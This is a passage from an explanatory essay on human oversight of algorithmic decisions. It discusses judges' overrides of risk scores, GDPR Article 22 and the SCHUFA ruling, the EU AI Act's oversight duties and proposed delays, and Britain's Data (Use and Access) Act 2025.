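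Incentives can also lead judges to base decisions on something other than the facts of the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Whether a defendant was detained could therefore depend partly on the election date, which is as arbitrary a factor as the judge's mood.

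Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every judge, because strict rules would hold back the best judges while full discretion lets the rest make decisions worse. An institution could allow overrides only for certain reasons, such as a medical condition missing from the file, and check whether those overrides turn out well. This would block some good overrides made for other reasons. But an institution that lets everyone override freely and never checks the results can't know whether the overrides are correcting the algorithm or bringing back noise.

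### What European law requires

American courts have treated a judge's discretion as a safeguard. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. European law goes further and gives people rights against fully automated decisions.

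Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

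The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only a general outline and argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells a screening algorithm, if employers almost always reject the people it scores badly.

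This test depends on how people use a score in practice. The admissions officers apparently did not draw strongly on theirs, whereas a recruiter who approves every recommendation does. Under the law, a decision counts as human only if someone has real influence over it. That requirement fits awkwardly with the evidence on overrides, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

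The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to improve human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education, welfare and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the computer too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements address some of the conditions that seem to make discretion work, but the Act doesn't expressly require organizations to test whether their staff's overrides improve decisions.

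The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When the duties bind a particular employer depends on the amendment's final form. The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

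Britain moved further in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with permission to make most of them, subject to safeguards. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. An organization must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so token approval by a human shouldn't exempt an organization from these duties.

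The British approach relies mainly on human review after someone complains. This could focus reviewers' limited time on people who have information the computer lacked, such as the fruit picker who still has her payslips. It helps less when someone doesn't realize the decision was wrong or can't afford to wait for a correction.
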